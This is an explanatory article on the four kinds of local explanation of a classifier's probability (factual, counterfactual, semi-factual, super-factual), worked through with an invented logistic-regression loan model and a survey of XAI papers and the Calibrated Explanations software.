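# Factual, counterfactual, semi-factual and super-factual explanations of probabilistic predictions

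## What is a probabilistic prediction, and what can be asked about it?

Factual, counterfactual, semi-factual and super-factual explanations are four types of answer to a question about a single prediction. The prediction is a probability produced by a statistical model, such as a 60% chance that a loan applicant will be refused. A factual explanation accounts for that probability by citing the applicant's actual circumstances. The other three types describe what the probability would have been if those circumstances had been different. These terms are used in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that tries to make the output of machine-learning models understandable to people.

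People affected by automated decisions have practical reasons to want such answers, and in the European Union they also have a legal right to some of them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had judged the customer's credit insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the customer was entitled to learn which personal data were used in the decision and how, and providing the algorithm would not be enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual question.

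### From features to a probability

A classifier is a model that assigns cases to classes, such as "spam" and "not spam" or "accept" and "refuse". Each case is called an instance, and its measured properties, such as income or debt, are its features. Many classifiers first compute a probability for each class and then use these probabilities to choose a class.

Lending is a convenient example because its models are often simple. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) notes that credit scorecards are still widely used in retail lending. They are usually estimated with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites a European Banking Authority figure that 54% of European banks were using AI for credit scoring by November 2024.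 Yet logistic regression and closely related models still dominate the estimation of default risk, mainly because people can understand them, although they are often too simple to capture complicated patterns in the data.

The worked example throughout is an invented model of this kind. Real scorecards usually predict default, for instance a payment 90 days overdue within some fixed period. The invented model predicts refusal directly, which keeps the wording short, as if a bank had trained it on its loan officers' past decisions. It gives one applicant a 0.60 probability of refusal.

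Logistic regression adds on the log-odds scale rather than the probability scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The applicant's odds of refusal are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, or three to two. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.405. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of one half, and positive log-odds mean a higher probability and negative log-odds a lower one.

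In the loan model each extra $1,000 of income lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.10, and each extra $1,000 of debt raises them by 0.05. If *a* is the change in the applicant's income and *d* the change in debt, both in thousands of dollars, then the log-odds *z* are

z = 0.405 − 0.10a + 0.05d

The applicant's present income and debt, along with the model's constant term, are already inside the 0.405. To get back to a probability, the model passes *z* through the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve:

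p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With z = 0.405, e^(−0.405) is about 0.667, and 1 / 1.667 gives 0.60 again. The curve never reaches 0 or 1, however large or small the sum is. Google's *Logistic regression*, a page from a machine learning course, gives 0.9933 for log-odds of 5 and 0.00004 for log-odds of −10.

In this model, a given change in a feature always has the same effect on the log-odds, which, as Schwartz and colleagues explain, amounts to multiplying the odds by a constant. An extra $1,000 of income multiplies this applicant's odds of refusal by e^(−0.10), about 0.905, and an extra $1,000 of debt multiplies them by about 1.051. A dollar of income therefore has twice as large an effect on the log-odds as a dollar of debt. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. The first extra $1,000 of income lowers this applicant's probability of refusal from 0.600 to 0.576, a drop of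 2.4 percentage points. For somebody starting at 0.953, the same $1,000 lowers it by only about half a point.

### From a probability to a decision

Somebody has to decide which probabilities are high enough to act on, such as whether a probability of 0.60 is enough to refuse a loan. This cut-off is called the decision threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of estimating a probability, such as the chance of rain, from the decision problem of acting on it, such as whether to take an umbrella.

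The library's default threshold is 0.5, and the bank in the example uses the same value. It refuses a loan when the probability of refusal is above 0.5, so it refuses the applicant, whose probability is 0.60. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.5, however. A physician who would rather order an unnecessary test than miss a cancer will act on a much lower probability, and in an insurance example from the same manual the best threshold is around 0.02. Moving the threshold changes only the decisions, not the probabilities. If the bank had set its threshold at 0.65, this applicant would have got the loan with the same income, debt and probability of refusal.

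The decision also contains less information than the probability. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that gives one email a 0.51 probability of being spam and another 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, both go into the spam folder, and someone looking there can't tell the borderline case from the obvious one. At a threshold of 0.95, only the second email goes there.

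### Whether the probability means what it appears to mean

A model can output 0.60 without the event happening 60% of the time. The model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In the standard example, given in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), about 80% of the instances to which a calibrated classifier assigns 0.8 belong to the class in question. For the loan model, calibration would mean that loan officers refused about 60 in every 100 applicants who scored 0.60. Calibration is a property of the model's predictions across a group, so no single applicant's outcome can confirm or refute it.

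Calibration is separate from the ability to tell cases apart. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, points out that a model may rank every patient correctly from lowest to highest risk and still overestimate every risk. Calibration also varies between methods. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, logistic regression tends to be well calibrated without further adjustment, while naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of each other within each class, tends to push its probabilities towards 0 or 1. Random forests, which average many decision trees, seldom give probabilities near either extreme.

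The common remedy is to learn a correction to the model's probabilities from cases held back from training, without changing the model itself. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five such corrections on 21 classifiers. The best of them cut log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, by 14% on average, but some already strong models got worse. With the decision threshold fixed at 0.5, the largest average gain in accuracy was about 0.008%. Somebody who checked only the share of correct decisions would therefore have seen almost no change, even when the probabilities had changed a good deal.

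Poor calibration can change the decision being explained. Suppose officers had refused only 45% of the applicants scoring 0.60. The corrected probability would be 0.45, below the threshold, so there would be no refusal to explain. *Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) assumes, without testing it, that explaining a poorly calibrated model is of questionable value for supporting decisions. The assumption is reasonable, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model and still mislead about the risk if the model is wrong about the risk.

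### Explaining one prediction after the fact

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, for example that income counts for twice as much as debt, while a local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as the 0.60 predicted for this applicant. Factual, counterfactual, semi-factual and super-factual explanations are all local.

These explanations are also usually post-hoc, meaning they are produced after the prediction, from a model that is already finished. In *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, Kenny and Keane (2020) call post-hoc explanations after-the-fact justifications for why a model made its prediction. The approach developed around models too complicated to understand directly, such as deep neural networks. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) contrast it with choosing a model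 that people can understand directly, and they mention the common objection that post-hoc techniques mostly approximate the model. An approximation leaves out corner cases and may misdescribe what the model computes.

That objection does not apply to the loan model, because anyone can work out the answers exactly from the two formulas above. With a neural network, we would have to change the inputs, run the model again and record the output. The same questions can be asked about both models, but the answers are easier to check when the model is small and readable. In either case, the answers are about the model. Under the bank's formula, a higher income would have lowered the probability of refusal, but this does not show whether a higher income would have made the applicant a better borrower.

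The applicant might put four questions to the bank:

- "Why was I refused?" The answer is a factual explanation, which shows how the applicant's actual features led to the 0.60.
- "What would have got me accepted?" This calls for a counterfactual explanation, a change to the features that reverses the decision. It typically begins "if only".
- "What could I have changed and still been refused?" A semi-factual explanation gives a change that leaves the refusal standing, typically in the form "even if".
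- "What would have made refusal more certain?" Here the answer is a super-factual explanation: a change that pushes the probability of refusal above 0.60.

Kenny and Keane have an imaginary loan system word the first three. Its factual explanation cites a previous customer with the same profile who asked for the same amount and was also refused. The counterfactual is that a slightly lower amount would have been accepted. The semi-factual is that even a slightly lower amount would still have met with refusal. (The last two cannot both be true of one applicant and one amount, so they are best read as samples of wording.)

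*Ensured* (Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary, 2024) uses all four names and also calls the types "modal narratives". Modal means concerned with what is possible or necessary. The word fits the last three questions best, because each is about a changed version of the applicant, called an alternative, and the probability the model gives to that version. The factual explanation is about the applicant as he or she is.

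*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) presents a bank of questions that users might ask an AI system, compiled first from the research literature and then from interviews with 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM. Three of the applicant's four questions have their own category. "Why" is the factual question. "How to be that" (counterfactual) asks what would have to change for a different prediction, often the smallest such change. "How to still be this" (semi-factual) asks how much could change without changing the prediction, often the largest such change. The super-factual question has no category of its own and falls under the general heading "What if". This suggests that it is the least familiar of the four, but the list is weak evidence about what people want, since its first version came from what existing algorithms could answer.

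It also depends more than the other questions on having a probability. The table shows the applicant's actual case and four alternatives.

| Change to the applicant | Log-odds | Probability of refusal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 0.600 | Refuse |
| $5,000 more income | −0.095 | 0.476 | Accept |
| $4,000 more income | 0.005 | 0.501 | Refuse |
| $2,000 more income | 0.205 | 0.551 | Refuse |
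| $3,000 less income | 0.705 | 0.669 | Refuse |

The last column shows only that $5,000 more income reverses the decision and that the other three changes do not. The probabilities also show how far each change moves the prediction and in which direction: $4,000 more brings the applicant to the very edge of acceptance, $2,000 more covers about half the distance, and $3,000 less moves the applicant the other way. Löfström and colleagues, in *Calibrated Explanations*, give much the same reason for explaining probabilities instead of labels, namely that they carry richer information. An applicant wondering whether to wait a year and try again would be encouraged by "even if you had earned $2,000 more" but not by "even if you had earned $3,000 less", yet without the probabilities both statements would describe only a change after which the bank still refuses.

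## How does the decision threshold separate the types of explanation?

An alternative's type depends on its own probability, the original probability and the decision threshold. In *Ensured*, Löfström and colleagues first separate factual explanations from those that involve alternatives. An explanation that involves an alternative is counterfactual if the alternative changes the decision. If it doesn't, the explanation is semi-factual when the original decision becomes less probable and super-factual when it becomes more probable.

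The same group's earlier papers called every alternative "counterfactual", including those that left the decision unchanged. *Ensured* drops that usage as "too simplistic and somewhat misleading" and renames the whole family "alternative explanations". The release notes for the group's software (Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of calibrated-explanations*) give the plainest wording of the new division. The semi-factual filter keeps alternatives that reduce the probability of the prediction without changing the prediction, and the super-factual filter keeps those that increase that probability.

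### Three zones on one scale

Löfström and colleagues state their definitions for two classes and a threshold of 0.5. The margin, which is the distance from the probability to the threshold, counted as positive on the side of the original decision, extends them to any threshold. If the bank refused the applicant, a probability of refusal *p* has the margin

m = p − t

where *t* is the threshold. If the bank accepted the applicant, the original decision lies below the threshold, and the margin is t − p. Call the original margin m₀ and the alternative's margin m₁. The alternative is

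- counterfactual if m₁ < 0
- semi-factual if 0 < m₁ < m₀
- super-factual if m₁ > m₀

For the refused loan applicant, m₀ is 0.600 − 0.5 = 0.100. Changing only the income gives one alternative of each type:

| Change in income | Log-odds | Probability of refusal | Margin | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 more | −0.195 | 0.451 | −0.049 | Counterfactual |
| $2,000 more | 0.205 | 0.551 | 0.051 | Semi-factual |
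| $5,000 less | 0.905 | 0.712 | 0.212 | Super-factual |

With everything else fixed, the change in income determines the type of explanation. Any loss is super-factual, any gain of less than $4,050 is semi-factual, and any larger gain is counterfactual. The $4,050 boundary comes from the formula, where 4.05 × 0.10 cancels the original log-odds of 0.405.

An alternative's type depends on the combined effect of all its changed features. On its own, $6,000 more income is a counterfactual change because it would reverse the refusal, while $8,000 more debt is a super-factual change because it would raise the probability to 0.691. Together they make a semi-factual change, with log-odds of 0.405 − 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.205, the same as $2,000 more income alone.

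The type also depends only on the order of the three numbers, not on the distances between them. Alternatives at 0.599 and 0.501 are both semi-factual, although the first would leave the applicant barely better off and the second would leave them almost accepted. Measuring the margin in log-odds would change its size but not the type, because log-odds rise whenever the probability does.

### Ties and unchanged probabilities

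The inequalities do not cover an alternative whose probability is exactly at the threshold, so its type depends on the bank's rule for ties. The bank refuses only above 0.5, so with exactly $4,050 more income the applicant reaches 0.500 and gets the loan, which makes the change counterfactual. For somebody the bank had already accepted, a change that leads to exactly 0.500 would be semi-factual, because the bank would still accept them.

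Some alternatives leave the probability where it was. An extra $1,000 of income and an extra $2,000 of debt cancel out exactly in the loan model, so this differently placed applicant still has a 0.600 probability of refusal. Since the probability neither falls nor rises, the alternative is neither semi-factual nor super-factual, and the simplest convention is to leave it outside both types. (Changing only features that the model ignores has the same effect, and some researchers treat such changes as a type of their own, the alterfactual explanation.)

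If the original probability is exactly on the threshold, m₀ is zero and there is no room for semi-factuals between the two. Löfström and colleagues conclude that all three concepts lose their meaning at exactly 0.5. The bank's tie rule could still give two of them a meaning. An applicant at 0.500 gets the loan, so anything that raises the probability of refusal is counterfactual and anything that lowers it is super-factual. But these labels would depend only on the tie rule, and they would swap if the bank had chosen to refuse at 0.500.

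### Moving the threshold

If the bank changes only its decision threshold, the probabilities in the table stay the same, but some of the explanations change type.

| Change in income | Probability of refusal | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| $6,000 more | 0.451 | Semi-factual | Counterfactual | Super-factual |
| $2,000 more | 0.551 | Semi-factual | Semi-factual | Super-factual |
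| $5,000 less | 0.712 | Super-factual | Super-factual | Counterfactual |

At a threshold of 0.40 the bank is stricter, and the applicant would need about $8,100 more income to get the loan instead of $6,000 more. The stricter threshold moves only the border between semi-factuals and counterfactuals. The super-factual alternative keeps its label, as it would at any threshold below 0.60, because as long as the loan is refused, an alternative is super-factual if its probability exceeds the original one.

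With a threshold of 0.65, the bank accepts the applicant, so the decision to explain is now an acceptance. Any rise in income makes that decision safer, so the two alternatives with more income are both super-factual. A $5,000 drop in income would reverse the decision and is therefore counterfactual. A $1,000 drop is semi-factual because it gives a probability of 0.624, which is closer to the threshold but still below it.

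The labels therefore depend on the decision rule as well as the model. Two banks could use the same model and give the same applicant very different explanations. A bank with a threshold of 0.40 could truthfully say "even if you had earned $6,000 more, we would have refused you", while a bank with a threshold of 0.65 could truthfully say "if you had earned $5,000 less, we would have refused you". Anyone checking either statement would need to know that bank's threshold.

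Correcting a poorly calibrated model can have the same effect as moving the threshold. If a correction changed this applicant's refusal to an acceptance but kept the probabilities in the same order, the explanation based on $2,000 more income would change from semi-factual to super-factual.

### A region or its most extreme point

The inequalities define regions, and every alternative inside a region has that region's type. But in words, Löfström and colleagues define a counterfactual as the *minimal* modification that changes the prediction, and a semi-factual as the *maximum* modification that does not, so each definition picks out one point from its region. They give no extreme for super-factuals. Any change that makes the predicted class more probable qualifies, although they also mention factors that prevent the counterfactual from happening, which is closer to the older use of "super-factual"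 in organisational history.

Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanations that use real cases from the training data, write the extreme definitions as formulas. In slightly simplified notation, where h(x) is the class the model predicts for an instance *x* and *dist* is some measure of distance, they are

CF(x) = arg min dist(x, x′), over all x′ with h(x′) ≠ h(x)

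SF(x) = arg max dist(x, x′), over all x′ with h(x′) = h(x)

"Arg min" means the x′ with the smallest distance, and "arg max" means the x′ with the largest. The counterfactual is therefore the nearest case with a different prediction, and the semi-factual is the farthest case with the same prediction.

If the applicant's income can rise only in steps of $1,000, the smallest rise that reverses the refusal is $5,000, and the largest rise that does not is $4,000. Neither $6,000 nor $2,000 would qualify under these definitions, even though $6,000 clearly reverses the refusal and $2,000 clearly does not.

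The semi-factual formula gives an odd result, however, if income can fall as well as rise. For anyone who earns more than $4,000, the largest change in income that still results in refusal is losing all of it. With debt there is no largest change, because more debt only makes refusal more probable. Both changes are super-factual in the threshold scheme. Poché and colleagues avoid the lack of a largest change by choosing only among real cases from the training data, where there is always a farthest one. They also propose that a semi-factual should lie close to the decision boundary, the border in feature space where the prediction switches, and in the direction of the nearest part of that boundary. The Poché group calls the requirement about direction "counterfactual alignment". In the loan model, it would rule out losing income or taking on debt.

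Finding an extreme also requires a way to compare changes in different features. Our applicant could reach the threshold with $4,050 more income or $8,100 less debt. The income change is smaller in dollars, but somebody with savings and a fixed salary might find it easier to pay off the debt. Assigning an alternative to a region doesn't require this comparison, because its probability is enough to place it.

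Although *Ensured* words two of its definitions as extremes, its experiments count every alternative in each region. In one of them, Löfström and colleagues trained random forests to classify wines, set aside 500 cases for calibration and changed one feature at a time. In another they did the same for Californian house prices, asking whether a price was below a chosen value. The average numbers of alternatives were:

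| Data | Counterfactual | Semi-factual | Super-factual | All alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1.98 | 9.47 | 3.52 | 15.23 |
| California housing | 1.70 | 10.95 | 14.93 | 28.38 |

The three types do not quite add up to the total, because the group counts a few alternatives separately when their probability is too uncertain to place on one side of the threshold. The houses have only ten features, so an average of almost 11 semi-factuals is more than one "maximum" per feature. In both experiments, most alternatives left the decision unchanged. The number of each type depends on which changes the method tries, so the proportions may not hold for other methods or data.

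A definition based on an extreme, such as the smallest pay rise that would have secured the loan, is more useful to an applicant who wants one answer. Someone with a list of 28 alternatives first needs the regions to sort them, and can then look for an extreme within each region.

### The wider meaning of "semi-factual"

Most research on semi-factuals doesn't divide the same-decision alternatives. Aryal and Keane's survey of this research, *"Even if" Explanations* (2023), lists what a good semi-factual needs. The basic condition is that some features differ while the outcome stays the same, and it doesn't specify whether the probability rises or falls. Kenny and Huang's *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023) likewise defines a semi-factual as a modified instance that remains in its original class.

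On this wider definition, super-factuals are a subset of semi-factuals, whereas in the threshold scheme no alternative can be both. For example, the bank would still refuse the applicant if their income were $5,000 lower. The explanation "even if you had earned $5,000 less, you would have been refused" therefore meets Aryal and Keane's basic condition for semi-factuals, but it is super-factual in the scheme of *Ensured*. In the housing experiment, the wider definition would raise the average number of semi-factuals from 10.95 to 25.88, even without counting the uncertain cases.

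Many researchers who use the wider definition still prefer alternatives that move towards the boundary. A diagram in Aryal and Keane's survey shows two semi-factuals for a refused applicant, one with double the income and one with triple. They judge the tripled income better because it is farther from the original and closer to the boundary. They also want a semi-factual to be convincing but surprising, for instance because people expected the change to alter the outcome. A refused applicant would hardly expect to be accepted on a lower income, so most super-factuals would fail this test.

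*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the most recent definition of this kind. It maximises the distance on one key feature while keeping the other features close to their original values. The instance must keep its class and remain plausible given the data. The distance is an absolute difference, so a rise and a fall of the same size score equally. But the paper's loan examples all move towards the decision boundary. One customer was refused $70,000 and would still have been refused $10,000, while another was accepted for $20,000 and could have borrowed $65,000, but not $70,000. The formula would equally allow "even if you had asked for only $2,000, we would have accepted you", which is true but doesn't help a customer who wants to borrow more.

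The direction of a change matters less to Kenny and Huang, who explain favourable decisions and look for changes that would benefit the person. They call this benefit "gain" and point out that it need not follow the model's probabilities. In their loan diagram, one of the semi-factuals moves away from the decision boundary. It would be super-factual in the threshold scheme, but it can still be worth telling the customer about. If semi-factuals were defined as moving towards the boundary, Kenny and Huang's method would miss some of the cases it is meant to find.

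*"Even if ..."* (2022), by Artelt and Hammer, defines semi-factuals more narrowly, for systems with a reject option. These systems abstain from making a prediction when their certainty is below a threshold, as when a phishing filter passes a doubtful email to the security team. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the system abstains because its certainty is 0.60. Artelt and Hammer want a semi-factual to keep the system abstaining, with certainty no lower than before and preferably higher. An alternative with a certainty of 0.70 meets both requirements. One at 0.50 would be a semi-factual under the wider definition, but here it incurs a penalty.

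This matches the semi-factual zone of the threshold scheme, except that it also includes an unchanged certainty. The algorithm enforces it through penalties in a weighted sum rather than as a strict rule, so it can return alternatives that break one of the requirements. Even so, the restriction to changes that approach the threshold was in use two years before *Ensured*, which adds a category for changes that move away from it.

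### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the model usually predicts the class with the highest probability, so 0.5 is no longer the boundary. With three classes, the highest probability can be little more than a third.

Suppose the bank adds a third outcome, in which a loan officer reviews the application by hand. The model gives one applicant probabilities of 0.45 for refusal, 0.35 for review and 0.20 for acceptance, so it predicts refusal. A change in the applicant's circumstances then changes these to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.04. This alternative is a counterfactual because the prediction has changed to review, even though refusal has become more probable, as it would in a super-factual. The probability of refusal rose by two percentage points, but that of review rose by 14 and is now the highest.

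This can't happen with two classes, because one class's gain is the other's loss. With more than two, we can define the margin as the probability of the originally predicted class minus the highest probability among the other classes. This new margin falls from 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10 to 0.47 − 0.49 = −0.02, and the negative value correctly marks the alternative as counterfactual. With two classes, the new margin is p − (1 − p) = 2(p − 0.5), which is twice the old margin at a threshold of 0.5, so every alternative keeps its type.

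The lead can also grow while the probability falls. If the probabilities had changed to 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, the probability of refusal would have fallen by three percentage points, but its lead would have widened from 0.10 to 0.13. This change is semi-factual when measured by probability but super-factual when measured by lead. The lead seems the better measure of how secure the decision is. The probability may matter more to somebody who cares about one particular outcome, such as a patient worried about one of several possible diagnoses.

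The term "counterfactual" also becomes less informative when there are several classes, because the decision can change in more than one way. The applicant whose refusal turned into a review has a counterfactual explanation, but the probability of acceptance dropped from 0.20 to 0.04. A counterfactual explanation therefore has to include the new outcome.

The software described in *Calibrated Explanations for Multi-Class* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2024) computes a calibrated probability for each class against all the others together and predicts the class with the highest probability. Its explanations show only the probability of that class. In a demonstration on glass fragments with six possible origins, the model correctly and confidently identified one fragment as a type of window glass. A lower magnesium content would have reduced the probability to somewhere between 0.37 and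 0.59, which the paper calls inconclusive. Even an exact probability of 0.40 would not have settled the type of explanation, because 0.40 may or may not be the highest of the six probabilities. The reader would need to see the probabilities of the other classes, which the paper leaves for future work.

The other alternatives for that fragment would all have left fairly strong support for the predicted class. The paper calls them all "counterfactual" because it uses the group's older terminology.

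### Predicting a number

In regression, a model predicts a number, such as the price of a house, so there may be no decision to reverse. Löfström and colleagues suggest in *Ensured* that if higher values are better, any alternative with a lower prediction could count as counterfactual and any with a higher prediction as super-factual. If lower values are better, the labels swap. Semi-factuals would serve no useful purpose, because they lie between the original prediction and the threshold, and without a threshold nothing separates a small fall in the prediction from a large one.

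The Calibrated Explanations software still offers all three filters in plain regression. According to the *Ensured Explanations Playbook* in its documentation, the super-factual filter keeps alternatives with higher predictions, while the semi-factual and counterfactual filters both keep those with lower predictions, so there is no difference between the last two types.

A threshold on the predicted value restores the distinction. For example, a lender might accept a house as security only if a model predicts a price of at least $200,000. The model predicts $230,000 for one house, so the lender accepts it. An alternative with a predicted price of $210,000, perhaps the same house without its garage, is semi-factual. One at $190,000 is counterfactual, and one at $250,000 is super-factual. The margin works as before but is now measured in dollars.

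This treats a predicted price of $201,000 as safely above the limit, although the real price could easily be lower. The lender might prefer to know the probability that the house is worth at least $200,000. *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to get this probability from any ordinary regression model. The method takes the model's errors on cases held back from training and adds each one to the new prediction, which gives a distribution of possible values.

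Suppose the lender has 99 such cases, and in 20 of them the house sold for over $30,000 less than the model predicted. Adding each error to $230,000 gives 99 possible prices, 20 of which are below $200,000. The method divides by one more than the number of cases, so the probability of a price below $200,000 is about 20/100, or 0.20. (A small random term can increase this by up to 0.01, and the software then calibrates the result again.) The probability that the house is worth at least $200,000 is therefore about 0.80.

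There are now two thresholds. The value threshold, $200,000, defines the event whose probability the model estimates. The probability threshold is how probable that event must be for the lender to accept the house. *Ensured* sets the probability threshold at 0.5 by choosing whichever of "below" and "not below" is more probable, but a cautious lender could require 0.90.

Moving the probability threshold changes only the decision and the types of explanation. Suppose a second bathroom would raise the probability from 0.80 to 0.85. For a lender who requires 0.50, the house is already acceptable, so the bathroom is super-factual. For a lender who requires 0.90, the bathroom is semi-factual because it brings the house closer to acceptance but leaves the probability too low. Moving the value threshold changes the probability itself. If the first lender asked instead whether the house was worth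 at least $230,000, and the model's errors were as often positive as negative, the probability would be about 0.50, roughly equal to that lender's probability threshold.

Super-factual alternatives can also point in opposite directions in plain and probabilistic regression. In plain regression, the software's super-factual filter always keeps alternatives with higher predictions. In one of the housing examples in *Ensured*, the model instead estimates the probability that a price is below a chosen threshold. Löfström and colleagues note that an increase in this probability makes a higher price less likely, so for a house on the cheap side of the threshold, the super-factual alternatives make a low price more probable.

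Since October 2024 the software has also accepted a lower and an upper value together, to estimate the probability that the true value falls between them. With limits of $200,000 and $300,000, raising a house's predicted price from $230,000 to $250,000 would probably make the true price more likely to fall within the limits, but raising it to $350,000 would make that less likely. If the house was originally classified as inside the limits, a moderate increase in price could be super-factual and a large one counterfactual.

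## What does a factual explanation say?

Researchers use the name "factual explanation" for three different things: a similar past case with the same outcome, a rule that the applicant satisfies, and a list of how much each feature contributed to the probability. To give all three for the loan applicant we need actual amounts, so suppose the applicant earns $40,000 a year and owes $20,000. The bank could then say:

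- "We refused an earlier customer who earned $39,000 and owed $21,000."
- "We refuse everyone who earns $44,000 or less and owes $20,000 or more."
- "Compared with a typical applicant, your income added 24 percentage points to your probability of refusal, and your debt added 7."

### A similar past case

*Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) uses "factual" for a past case, as Kenny and Keane do. In its example, a woman who was refused credit learns that another woman with rather little money was refused too. Seeing a similar case is meant to help people understand the model, because similar cases lead to similar decisions. But the fictional credit model uses income and ignores gender, while the past case mentions both and doesn't show which one mattered.

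A past case also explains a decision better than it explains a probability. If the loan model is calibrated, loan officers accepted about 40 of every 100 applicants with a predicted refusal probability of 0.60. So the bank could probably find a similar customer whom it accepted, and citing only one whom it refused would make the outcome look more certain than it was.

According to research cited by Poché and colleagues, the most similar case may not be the most convincing. A customer who owed $20,000 and earned $43,000 had a stronger claim to a loan than our applicant but was still refused, so that refusal is a better precedent than the refusal of somebody earning $39,000. It also comes close to an "even if" explanation.

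### A rule that the applicant satisfies

*Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making* (Guidotti, Monreale et al.) defines an explanation as one factual rule paired with a set of counterfactual rules. In its example, a model denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car. The factual rule is that the model denies loans to clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less. The counterfactual rules are that the model would grant the loan if the applicant's income were above 900, or if the applicant were an employer instead of a clerk.

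Their method, LORE, doesn't require knowledge of how the model works. It generates artificial applicants who resemble the real one, about half with the same decision and half with the opposite one. It then trains a small decision tree to reproduce the model's decisions on these applicants. The branch that the real applicant follows becomes the factual rule, and branches that end in the opposite decision supply the counterfactual rules.

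The tree only approximates the model, so their decisions can differ, even for the applicant in question. Guidotti and colleagues tested nine combinations of data set and model, and the tree's decision for the instance being explained matched the model's in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the combination. In the remaining cases, the rule explains a decision that the model didn't make.

The rule for our applicant follows from the bank's formula, and everyone who satisfies the rule has a probability of refusal of at least 0.501. The rule is sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Somebody who earns $45,000 and owes $25,000 doesn't satisfy it, but the bank would still refuse them, with a probability of 0.539.

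The rule also covers applicants with probabilities of both 0.501 and 0.99, so it explains the decision but not the probability. *ReasonX* (2026) attaches a number to each factual rule, and its meaning depends on how the decision tree is used. If the tree is the model being explained, the number estimates how often the rule's prediction matches the true outcome. If the tree stands in for another model, the number estimates how often the rule's prediction matches that model's. Our rule matches the loan model's decisions 100% of the time, but it matches the loan officers' past decisions less often because they accepted some of the applicants it covers.

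### A list of contributions

Many methods for dividing a prediction among its features use Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. The best known of these methods, SHAP, compares the instance with a baseline, which here can be a typical applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $14,000. The loan model gives this applicant a 0.290 probability of refusal, so the contributions must account for a difference of 0.310.

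Replacing the typical income with our applicant's raises the probability from 0.290 to 0.526, an increase of 0.236. If we replace the debt first, the same change in income raises the probability from 0.355 to 0.600, an increase of 0.244. The Shapley value of income is the average over the two orders, 0.240. The average for debt is 0.070, and the two values add up to the total increase of 0.310.

More features mean more orders to average over, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is intractable in general. The result also depends on the baseline. If the typical applicant had also earned $40,000, the contribution of income would have been zero.

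### How Calibrated Explanations computes a weight

Calibrated Explanations combines a rule with a contribution. Each of its factual rules consists of a condition that the instance meets and a weight for that feature. Löfström and colleagues compute the weight as follows:

1. Calibrate the model on cases held back from training, and record the instance's calibrated probability. (The calibration also gives a lower and an upper bound.)
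2. Change one feature to another value, leave the rest as they are, and record the new calibrated probability. Do the same for the feature's other possible values.
3. Average the new probabilities, leaving out the original one.
4. Subtract this average from the original probability. The difference is the feature's weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other feature.

If *p* is the original probability and p′₁ to p′ₙ are the new ones, the weight is

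w = p − (p′₁ + … + p′ₙ) / n

A positive weight means that the actual value makes the outcome more probable than the other values do on average.

Suppose the bank records income at only four levels: $35,000, $40,000, $42,000 and $46,000. In the previous section, we changed our applicant's income to each of the other three levels and got probabilities of 0.712, 0.551 and 0.451. Their average is about 0.571, so the weight of income is 0.600 − 0.571, or about 0.03.

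An income of $46,000 lowers the probability by 0.15 and reverses the refusal, even though the weight for income is only 0.03. The weight is small because it is an average, in which the rise of 0.11 at an income of $35,000 partly offsets the two falls. An applicant could easily conclude from the weight that income hardly mattered. They might even subtract 0.03 from 0.60, get 0.57, and wrongly decide that no change in income could have secured the loan.

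Averaging can also change which feature looks most important. If the other recorded levels of debt are $14,000, $16,000 and $18,000, the new probabilities are 0.526, 0.551 and 0.576, and the weight of debt is about 0.05. Debt then ranks above income, although none of these changes would reverse the decision or move the probability by more than 0.08. Löfström and colleagues write that averaging is only one option and that the best way to calculate the weights still needs theoretical analysis.

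### Numeric features

The procedure above is for features with a short list of possible values. For a numeric feature, the method finds the cut-off closest to the instance's value and uses only the calibration cases on the other side of it. It takes the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the feature among those cases and averages the probabilities these three values lead to. Löfström and colleagues rule out conditions of the form "between 0 and 2" because values below and above the range may lead to very different probabilities, which would make their average hard to interpret.

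This prevents the cancellation, but it makes the weight depend on the cut-off. Suppose the closest cut-off is $41,000 and the three incomes above it are $42,000, $46,000 and $50,000. The average probability is 0.453, so the condition "income of $41,000 or less" has a weight of about +0.15. If the closest cut-off is $39,000 and the three incomes below it are $25,000, $30,000 and $35,000, the average probability is 0.795, so the condition "income above $39,000" has a weight of about −0.20.

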